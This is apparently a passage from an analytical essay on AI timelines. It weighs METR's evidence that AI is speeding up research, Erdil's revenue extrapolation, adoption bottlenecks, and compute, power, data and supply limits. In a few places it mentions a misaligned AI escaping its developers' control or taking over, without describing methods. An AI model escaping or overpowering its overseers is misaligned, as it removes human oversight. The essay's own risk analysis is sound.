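Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The evidence supports quite different inputs. In Anthropic's staff surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about three and a half months because the latest model was above Anthropic's long-term trend. In a broader survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, so the gain doubled about every seven months.

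METR has also measured how much faster developers complete tasks with AI. The speedup was only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR (2026) considers this estimate unreliable and probably too low. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI.

The table shows what happens to the date when we change one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time. The required uplift stays at 20.

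| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 7 months | February 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |

The dates are within 20 months of one another, although the starting gains differ by a factor of 15, because an exponential trend quickly makes up for a low starting point. This supports the case for short timelines only if the trend continues. If the gain stopped doubling at an uplift of 10, the formula would give no useful date.

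### How the team's forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in spring 2025, described AI taking over AI research in 2027. By the end of 2025, the team had moved its forecasts to later dates.

Progress in 2025 had also given other forecasters reason to expect a later date. That August, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, reviewed the length of tasks that AI could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) found that this length was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024. But Greenblatt had thought much faster progress was possible, and much larger training runs had produced no very large jumps in capability.

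In 2026 the forecasts moved earlier each time:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues had several reasons for the change in April. The length of tasks that new models could complete had kept growing fast, and Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Coding agents had also become popular very quickly. By early February, nine months after its release, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year.

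The team also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario. In April it thought the world was moving about 65% as fast as the scenario, and in August 70–90% as fast. If METR was right, by November AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in November. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Many of these people were reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

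### A result the model gave less than 4%

METR's report came out less than three months after the August forecasts. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November.

The miss is evidence that the model's range was too narrow, though not proof, because a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes see a 4% event. Suppose the range was equally likely to be about right or much too narrow, and that a miss this bad would happen 4% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second. After the miss, the chance that the range was much too narrow rises from 50% to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.04), or about 83%. The 20% is invented, but any number well above 4% would also raise that chance.

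The miss counts against the model only if METR's estimate is right. If the true overall speed-up is 1.3-fold, AI's part of it is about 1.2-fold and the model may have done well. The model's range also covered only the uncertainty built into it. Others were surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected only a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up this year. Mowshowitz thinks they should not have been surprised, because Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold six weeks earlier, in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5.

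Lifland and colleagues responded to this error by moving their forecast sharply earlier, although the obvious response was to widen it. Moving it earlier can be reasonable, because learning that AI is already speeding up research rules out many of the slower futures. But the February 2027 date from the team's filtered simulation deserves some caution. With Kokotajlo's August settings, fewer than one in 25 simulations had a speed-up this large by November, so the date comes from a small and unusual group of simulations, in a model that had just failed a test. The team looked for the cause of the failure, including wrong inputs and flaws in the model's design, but reached no strong conclusion. Until they find it, the model's forecasts could be either too early or too late.

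### Objections to the evidence

Outsiders can't check most of METR's case. Anthropic had the right to remove private information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where Anthropic had made cuts. METR said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

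In an earlier case, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put the factor just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The private evidence in that case was more worrying than the public summary, which is some reason to trust METR's conclusion, though not a substitute for seeing the data.

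The 80% figure is weaker. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely accepted METR's findings but came to doubt this one. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

If experiment compute is twice what the old trend would have given, overall AI progress speeds up 1.24-fold without any help from AI. Tadepalli thinks this probably happened, because a lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that AI's share of the speedup falls below 50% after accounting for the extra compute. If the pace of progress doubled and AI's share were exactly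 half, AI's contribution would be about 1.4-fold instead of 1.7-fold.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must revise some belief about what drives it. If AI hasn't added much labour, then the same research effort must be producing more progress than before, which also makes fast progress more likely. This doesn't fully answer Tadepalli, who thinks research effort did rise, but through more compute. A lab can't keep increasing its experiment compute faster and faster unless it can get the chips, so this kind of acceleration would run out more easily.

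The staff polls behind the 12-fold figure are even weaker. Employees answered with emoji reactions in Slack, and METR treats the results as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

Tadepalli tests such claims by working out how much compute a lab should be willing to give up for the speed-up. In Greenblatt's model, making researchers seven times as fast multiplies software progress by 7^0.55, or about 2.9. Losing 91% of experiment compute multiplies it by 0.09^0.45, or about 0.34, which cancels the gain. A lab that got a sevenfold speed-up should therefore be willing to give up as much as 91% of its experiment compute to keep its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The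 median answer was 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

This is a good test, but it isn't conclusive. The OpenAI researchers compared newer AI with GPT-5.2, so their answers leave out any help GPT-5.2 was already giving them. They also work at a different company.

Lifland and colleagues also defend self-reports by arguing that if employees always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the reported gain still doubles as fast as the real one. Only exaggeration that grows over time would make the trend look too steep. But employees could well exaggerate more as AI improves and they become more excited about it.

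Some evidence comes from measured output rather than opinions. Anthropic reports that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, uses this figure to argue that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, several standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and AI may well write longer code than people do.

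Another objection is that AI may be improving mainly at tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and Lorica notes that it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. This objection matters less for a SAR than for TED-AI, because much of AI research produces measurable results. Tadepalli points out that many people with long timelines already expect AI to automate AI research. They doubt that this would quickly lead to AI that is superhuman at everything else, because reaching that level would require data from outside AI research. METR's report contains no evidence on this.

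Similarly, the report made Davidson much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. AI labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress so far without running out of compute for experiments. This rules out the strictest theories about bottlenecks, but compute could still become the limit later.

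Finally, most of this evidence comes from one company, although OpenAI's data also show its base models improving faster at predicting text in 2026. Google DeepMind is a possible counterexample. Tadepalli notes that it recently caught up on public benchmarks, even though its research seems to be less automated than Anthropic's. If automation were already decisive, Anthropic should have pulled further ahead. But DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

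### The probability left after 2030

The AI Futures Project's forecasters have not ruled out a much longer wait. They give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, which leaves 35–65% for 2028 or later. They think a SAR is likely in 2027, which leaves less than 50% for any other date. Some of that probability falls between 2028 and 2030, so the chance of a date after 2030 is smaller.

Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder had given more weight to later dates, especially Lifland's. Kokotajlo gave less than a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2030, Halstead between 10% and 50%, and Lifland a little under 50%. A SAR is harder to build than an Automated Coder, so the chance that it would arrive after 2030 was higher.

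## The case that the largest effects are decades away

Ege Erdil, whose median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045, judges progress by how much customers spend on AI. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan look at how quickly people and organisations can put AI to use. Both approaches suggest that the largest effects will come late, but only Erdil's also gives a reason to expect dangerous AI to come late. Slow adoption doesn't, because an AI lab could automate its own research long before AI changes most people's jobs.

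### Erdil's revenue extrapolation

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) argues that many people with short timelines are extrapolating from their impression of how much AI has improved in five years. No benchmark measures how close AI is to automating remote work, and the trend in labour's share of the US economy would put that automation a century or more away. Erdil instead uses revenue, particularly Nvidia's. Nvidia sells chips to AI labs and to the large technology companies that run data centres, and it publishes its accounts every quarter.

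Erdil's extrapolation ends when yearly revenue reaches $20 trillion, the point at which he counts remote work as fully automated. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so the worldwide figure would be about $30 trillion. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

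At the start of 2025, Nvidia was earning about $160 billion a year. If that doubled every year, it would reach $20 trillion in 2032, after seven doublings. That is close to Erdil's figure of seven to eight years for constant growth.

Erdil expects growth to slow. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled about ten times in the 1990s, but at most twice more between 2000 and 2025 after inflation. Nvidia's annualized revenue had also been rising in a straight line since early 2023, by about $20 billion each quarter. When revenue rises in a straight line, its growth rate halves each time revenue doubles, because the same increase is a smaller share of a larger total. Erdil finds that too pessimistic and prefers a middle estimate, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% per doubling.

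If the growth rate falls by a fraction *f* with each doubling, every doubling takes *r* = 1/(1 − *f*) times as long as the one before. When the first takes *d* years, *n* doublings take

*d* × (*r*ⁿ − 1) / (*r* − 1) years.

The table applies this to seven doublings, the first of which takes one year.

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Length of the seventh doubling | Total wait | Date reached |
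|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 7 years | 2032 |
| 30% | 8.5 years | 26 years | 2051 |
| 50% (a straight line) | 64 years | 127 years | 2152 |

Nvidia's actual straight line was shallower than the one in the table and would have taken about 250 years.

The formula doesn't support Erdil's claim that any slowdown would lead to a timeline of several decades, and that the exact figure of 30% therefore doesn't matter. If the growth rate falls by 25% per doubling, the wait is between 19 and 20 years, about Erdil's median, but if it falls by only 10%, the wait is about 10 years.

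The estimate depends just as much on the revenue target. If AI did all remote work for a tenth of what people now earn, the revenue would be $2 trillion instead of $20 trillion. On the 30% path, Nvidia would reach that in about six years instead of 26. Erdil therefore needs a reason to think AI won't do the work that cheaply.

### Why AI might not get around the slow path

Erdil's reason is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as moving around a room. The human brain did not evolve to do long division, so computers are billions of times faster at arithmetic. He estimates that they are only about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at the online research that OpenAI's Deep Research agent does. He expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on tasks that involve many steps, images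 and long documents, and a whole job contains many such tasks.

Erdil concludes that automating all remote work will at first take at least as much computation as the brains of today's remote workers perform. He estimates that a human brain does 10¹⁵ calculations per second, or about 10²⁵ for everyone alive. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, spending $10 trillion a year on them would buy ten times that total by 2045. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could match only about four million brains.

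The AI industry was also earning little for the computing power it used. In early 2025, its revenue was about $10,000 a year for each Nvidia H100, then a standard AI chip, or the equivalent computing power. That is close to the world's economic output per person, and revenue per chip had not grown since ChatGPT's release.

A software-only singularity could bypass all this, since it would need no extra chips. Erdil doubts one is likely. Researchers work in messy surroundings, and writing code and interpreting results are only part of the job, so automating AI research may be no easier than automating remote work in general. Progress also takes experiments and real-world data, which extra thinking can't replace. Many software advances work only in very large training runs, so software progress would slow if computing power stopped growing.

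Erdil called these arguments "not very strong". If they failed, he would give a software-only singularity about even odds. Overall, he gave about a 10% chance that within a decade algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months, while the stock of chips no more than doubled.

### How Erdil's premises have fared

Nvidia's revenue reached $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is an annual rate of about $463 billion. Erdil's straight line would have reached only about $300 billion by then, while the 30% path gives about $460 billion.

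The match with the 30% path is partly luck, because growth sped up when it should have slowed. Revenue grew at roughly 60% a year from early 2025 to October 2025, then by 103% over the next 12 months. But Nvidia expects growth to slow to about 75% in its next financial year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Revenue would then take 15 months to double instead of 12, a milder slowdown than Erdil's 30%.

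If the calculation restarts from October 2026, again with a first doubling of one year, constant growth still reaches $20 trillion in 2032. The delay brings the 30% path's date forward by 11 years, to 2040. The straight line reaches $20 trillion in 2068.

Nvidia's revenue is an imperfect measure of automation because it comes from companies buying chips in the hope of earning money later. The revenue of AI labs is closer to what customers think the work is worth, and it has moved much further from Erdil's path. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) combines OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue so that the trend isn't distorted by Anthropic overtaking OpenAI. The figures are run rates, which scale up recent revenue to a full year.

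| Date | Combined run rate | Yearly growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | – |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5-fold |

These figures from Epoch AI cover more than five doublings. If growth had slowed by 30% with each doubling, it would have been around 20% a year by August.

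Anthropic's growth has since shown signs of slowing. Its run rate rose from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). At that pace it would grow 2.4-fold in a year, whereas it more than tripled in the first quarter alone. Anthropic also warns in the filing that growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. But OpenAI's growth sped up. Its run rate rose from just over $40 billion in August to about $70 billion in late November, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Erdil may still be right that growth will slow eventually, but he was wrong about when this would start for the labs.

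His claim that revenue per chip would stay flat looks wrong too. The two labs' combined annualized revenue rose about 23-fold between the start of 2025 and late 2026, while Nvidia's yearly sales roughly tripled. Older chips stay in use, newer ones are better, and the labs may now use a larger share of them, but those factors probably don't explain the whole difference.

Erdil also expected no substantial acceleration in AI progress until AI had automated much of the economy. If METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled is right, it contradicts this prediction. The estimate is weaker evidence about whether a software-only singularity will happen, because a doubling is much less than a tenfold acceleration and extra computing power for experiments may explain part of the doubling.

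AI's results in mathematics are less of a problem for Erdil's view. They came much sooner than researchers had predicted, but evolution didn't prepare people for advanced mathematics, so Moravec's paradox suggests machines would do well at it early. The steady growth in the length of programming tasks that AI can finish is a bigger problem, since he expected long tasks to be slow and expensive for AI.

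Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has moved his dates earlier. He discussed them with Kokotajlo on a podcast in November. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives Erdil's median date for "full automation" as 2040, which happens to match the recalculated 30% path. If "full automation" includes physical work as well as remote work, his estimate has moved by more than five years.

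His view of a software-only singularity has changed more. He now gives it a 10–20% chance within three years. He earlier gave it 10% over a decade, which is about 3% in three years if spread evenly, although he may not have meant quite the same event both times.

### People and organisations as the limit

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on those capabilities.

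They give medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They want to know whether computer simulation could shorten this delay by replacing some of the testing, and whether regulators could work differently. The date of the effects therefore depends partly on reforms that nobody has made yet.

The position grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast what will set the pace of change, so they have no single year to revise.

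Some evidence from 2026 fits their view. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an Ars Technica report on a study of coding agents. The study found that programmers produced more code but did not release more software, because people still had to review the code and this used up the time saved. If this is typical, even a large gain on one task can do little for an organisation until the organisation changes the other steps.

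The three authors take recursive self-improvement seriously and are testing for it. AI has improved rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check, and they see a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research and write papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. OpenAI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem doesn't conflict with this, because a computer could check the proof. METR's finding doesn't either, since AI that can't choose a good research question can still speed up people who can. But the rejected papers show only what the agents of mid-2026 could do, and the authors plan to repeat the test with newer models.

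### Early capability, late effects

As described earlier, Ana and Ben both expected AI to be able to do any remote job in 2029 and to be widely used by 2036. Ben gave 2036 as his date for automation, but we can't infer from that whether AI will be dangerous in 2029. Erdil himself has given separate dates for the capability and its economic effects. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median date for US economic growth above 5% a year was 2055 to 2060, at least a decade after his date for automating remote work.

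Kapoor and colleagues' bottlenecks mostly apply to people using AI within the rules. A hospital has to wait for a trial to finish, but a misaligned AI trying to escape its developers' control does not. Their argument is still relevant to that danger, because they also reject the idea that a superintelligence could easily overpower institutions, and they want society to become more resilient. Good computer security, for example, could make a takeover harder. That might raise the level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous, but we still wouldn't know when AI will reach that level.

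Erdil's revenue method has a similar limitation. It estimates when AI will have taken over a vast amount of paid work, but a lab earns nothing directly from a model it uses only for its own research. His estimate of computing power also concerns the whole workforce. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* recounts that in 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil compared computers with a single brain and predicted human-level AI in 2029. Chips that together match four million brains are far too few to replace the world's remote workers, but they might be enough to do the work of a very large team of AI researchers.

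Erdil's late date bears on the risk threshold because he claims that automating AI research is about as hard as automating remote work in general. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the discussion with Kokotajlo, accepts part of the case against short timelines. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities and can't take over all white-collar work. Yet in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks those AI systems would then produce AI that equals the best experts in every field by 2030.

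Erdil thinks there is about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance at more than 50%.

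## What could slow or stop deep-learning progress even if nobody tries to

Erdil's late dates depend on AI growth slowing by itself. Each generation of AI has needed more money, chips, electricity and data than the one before, as well as new ideas, and labs could run short of any of these. A shortage can slow progress without anyone agreeing to limit research, but nobody can choose when it starts, so a safety plan can't count on one coming in time.

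### Money

A lab can train a larger model by running more chips for longer, but its costs rise almost as fast as the computing power it uses. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the second phase of Colossus, a data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A thousand times as much computing power would probably cost at least $10 trillion. Nobody knows whether such a project would earn the money back, so Epoch AI expects investors to fund smaller increases, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the returns before each new one. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

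The biggest builders of data centres are close to the limit of what they can pay for from their own income. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, expects a trillion dollars or more of further spending on data centres, but thinks AI labs will probably end up selling a commodity at low margins. If so, investors could become unwilling to fund more data centres even while the models keep improving.

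So far, OpenAI's and Anthropic's fast-growing revenue has kept investment coming. In May, Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Evans points out that this year's surge in demand came from one use, software development. Labs may need to find other uses before investors will pay for the next tenfold increase.

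### Chips and electricity

AI companies can't buy more chips than factories make. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, produced one to two million of Nvidia's H100s in 2024. Epoch AI thinks a $300 billion investment in computing power might need tens or hundreds of millions of chips.

Production of AI chips is still growing fast, though more slowly than just after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant. Epoch AI adds that the apparent slowdown could reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's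 next chips, Rubin, show up in the data.

Total computing power would keep growing even if chip sales levelled off. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year for long enough, the latest year accounts for 60% of all the computing power ever sold. If sales then stayed flat and no chips wore out, the total would still grow by 60% in the next year, 38% in the year after and 27% in the third. A ceiling on chip production would therefore slow progress gradually.

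Companies can also get more out of the chips they have. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. When computing power is short, companies can ration it. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that during a shortage this spring, Anthropic's subscribers used up their limits faster at peak hours, and OpenAI began closing its video service Sora as its coding assistant grew. Labs can protect their research by cutting back services in this way, so customers may notice a shortage long before research slows.

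More chips help only if they can work together. In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned that very large training runs cause data congestion between processors. Engineers have managed this well enough for companies to keep building larger sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

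All these chips need electricity. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state. The most advanced AI chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to *But won’t we run out of data*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, its demand for electricity would still grow about 1.79-fold a year (2.5 / 1.4), or about 18-fold in five years.

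Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Companies can get some electricity sooner by reopening old plants, as Microsoft plans to do at Three Mile Island. The book's website also argues, correctly, that power can't be a fundamental obstacle, because a person runs on about 100 watts. But that doesn't show how soon engineers could build anything as efficient as a brain.

### Longer construction times

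Epoch AI's 2025 essay argues that compute growth will slow because bigger projects take longer. A lab that once rented its chips within days now has to wait for buildings, power plants and eventually new factories:

| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
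| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time investors must wait to see what their money has earned, so they take longer to approve the next increase. At the time of this estimate, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and this was growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer waits to delay this until around 2035.

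A simplified example shows how the delays add up. At 2.2-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about three years, so a thousandfold increase takes about nine. If each tenfold step takes a year longer than the last, the next three steps take four, five and six years, 15 in total. If each step adds only four months, the total is 11 years. The size of the added delay therefore matters, and Epoch AI isn't sure of it. The same essay gives a year as its main estimate but later treats eight months as the usual figure and four as plausible.

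Several things can shorten the wait for more training compute. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data center in 122 days, although a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay for a huge project without waiting for returns. A lab can also give a larger share of its compute to training. Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one to two years, even if total compute grew more slowly.

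The 2026 data do not yet show the predicted slowdown. The largest data centre is doubling in size every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. But companies approved many of today's data centres one to three years ago, so these figures are weak evidence about the projects investors are considering now.

### Training data

Developers have already used much of the text on the internet for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measures how much past progress came from better data. Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of the published training methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Six years of better data reduced the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, while six years of better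 methods reduced it by a factor of only 3.7.

Much of that improvement may be hard to repeat. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 collections draw on the whole internet and use trained filters to select the most useful pages. As Patel and Han put it, "we're not generating more internet", and filtering the same pages again can bring only limited gains.

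The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because its largest models used only about 10¹⁹ calculations. Our World in Data gives an estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about 94 million times as many. Patel and Han suspect that large models need less careful filtering because they have the capacity to learn from poorer text as well.

The most common substitute for human-written text is synthetic data, which is text that AI writes to train other AI. Patel and Han did not test how well it works, but they have no particular reason to think it will fail. Labs can also train models on their own attempts at problems whose answers can be checked. Greenblatt, whom they cite, expects that automated researchers could find better data just by trying many mixtures and measuring the results.

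The book's website argues that a data shortage would last only until someone invents a method that learns from less data, which must be possible because people do it. But nobody knows whether inventing one would take months or decades.

### Diminishing returns and harder-to-find ideas

Errors get harder to remove as a model improves. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, calculate a minimum cost. With *n* training examples, the error falls at best in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many examples. They assume that the model must have more adjustable settings than there are examples, so it must also become four times as large. The cost of training depends on the number of settings multiplied by the number of examples, so halving the error takes

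4 × 4 = 16 times as much computation.

The computation used in practice was much higher. Across published models that label photographs in a test called ImageNet, computation rose with roughly the ninth power of performance, so halving the error would take 2⁹, or 512, times as much. The calculation fits today's language models less well, because they train on far more tokens than they have parameters. But they still need much more computation for each further improvement in prediction.

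Labs have responded by improving models in other ways. One is reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which a model tries tasks and developers reward good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. This approach has diminishing returns too. In 2024, Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* noted that OpenAI's chart for its first reasoning model, o1, had a logarithmic scale for computing power, so each equal gain in score required several times more computation than the last.

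Better algorithms can offset these rising costs, as long as researchers keep finding them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how long it takes for the computation needed for a given result to halve: eight, seven and a half, and six months. In 2020, Thompson and colleagues put the gain for image recognition at tenfold in three years, or a halving about every 11 months. These figures show no sign that progress in algorithms is slowing, but the tasks differ and many more people now work on the problem.

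Patel and Han's experiment suggests slower progress than the other estimates, which are roughly threefold a year. The gains over six years were 12-fold from data and 3.7-fold from methods, which multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. One possible reason for the lower figure is that many new methods work well only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but a much larger one four times as efficient.

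If many methods are like this, slower growth in compute would also slow progress in algorithms. Davidson thinks the effect is small. Labs probably measure their algorithmic gains every few months, and their compute grows only a little in that time, so most of the measured gain doesn't depend on that growth. But Davidson is guessing how labs measure these gains and wants them to publish the data.

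### War, crashes and restrictions

A war over Taiwan could suddenly cut off most of the supply of advanced chips, and new factories elsewhere would take years to build. Existing chips would still work, so progress would slow but probably not stop. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute, which is the product of the two, grows 7.5-fold a year and takes about 14 months to rise tenfold. If only algorithms improved, it would take about 25 months. The delay could be longer, because researchers would have no extra chips for their experiments.

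Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain.

A market crash could cut off investment even if nothing had gone wrong with AI itself. The book's website argues that AI is unlikely to have another "winter" like those between the 1970s and 1990s, when governments stopped paying for research that had produced few results. AI now earns a lot of money and depends mainly on private investors. But private investors can also pull out, and the largest companies now spend about as much cash on data centres as they bring in. Completed data centres would survive a crash, and a lab that still had money might be able to buy computing power cheaply.

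Local opposition could slow construction too. FutureParty notes that communities object to data centres because of higher electricity costs and pressure on water supplies. A developer who can't build in one town can usually try another, so scattered objections probably delay projects more than they prevent them. Limits across many American states at once would matter more, because Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China.

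Chip export rules mainly affect China. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese labs had been using chips abroad that they couldn't import. The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, The Business Times reported. Enforcement is imperfect. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Even strict enforcement would delay dangerous AI only if a Chinese lab would otherwise build it first, and American labs are currently ahead.

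### What happened after earlier predictions of a wall

Thompson and colleagues warned in 2020 that progress "along current lines" was rapidly becoming unsustainable. The computing power behind leading systems had grown about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019. They cited a translation system that had cost millions of dollars as an example of extreme spending. They thought researchers would have to make deep learning far more efficient or replace it. Researchers did make it more efficient, and companies also proved willing to spend thousands of times more than the sums that had seemed extreme.

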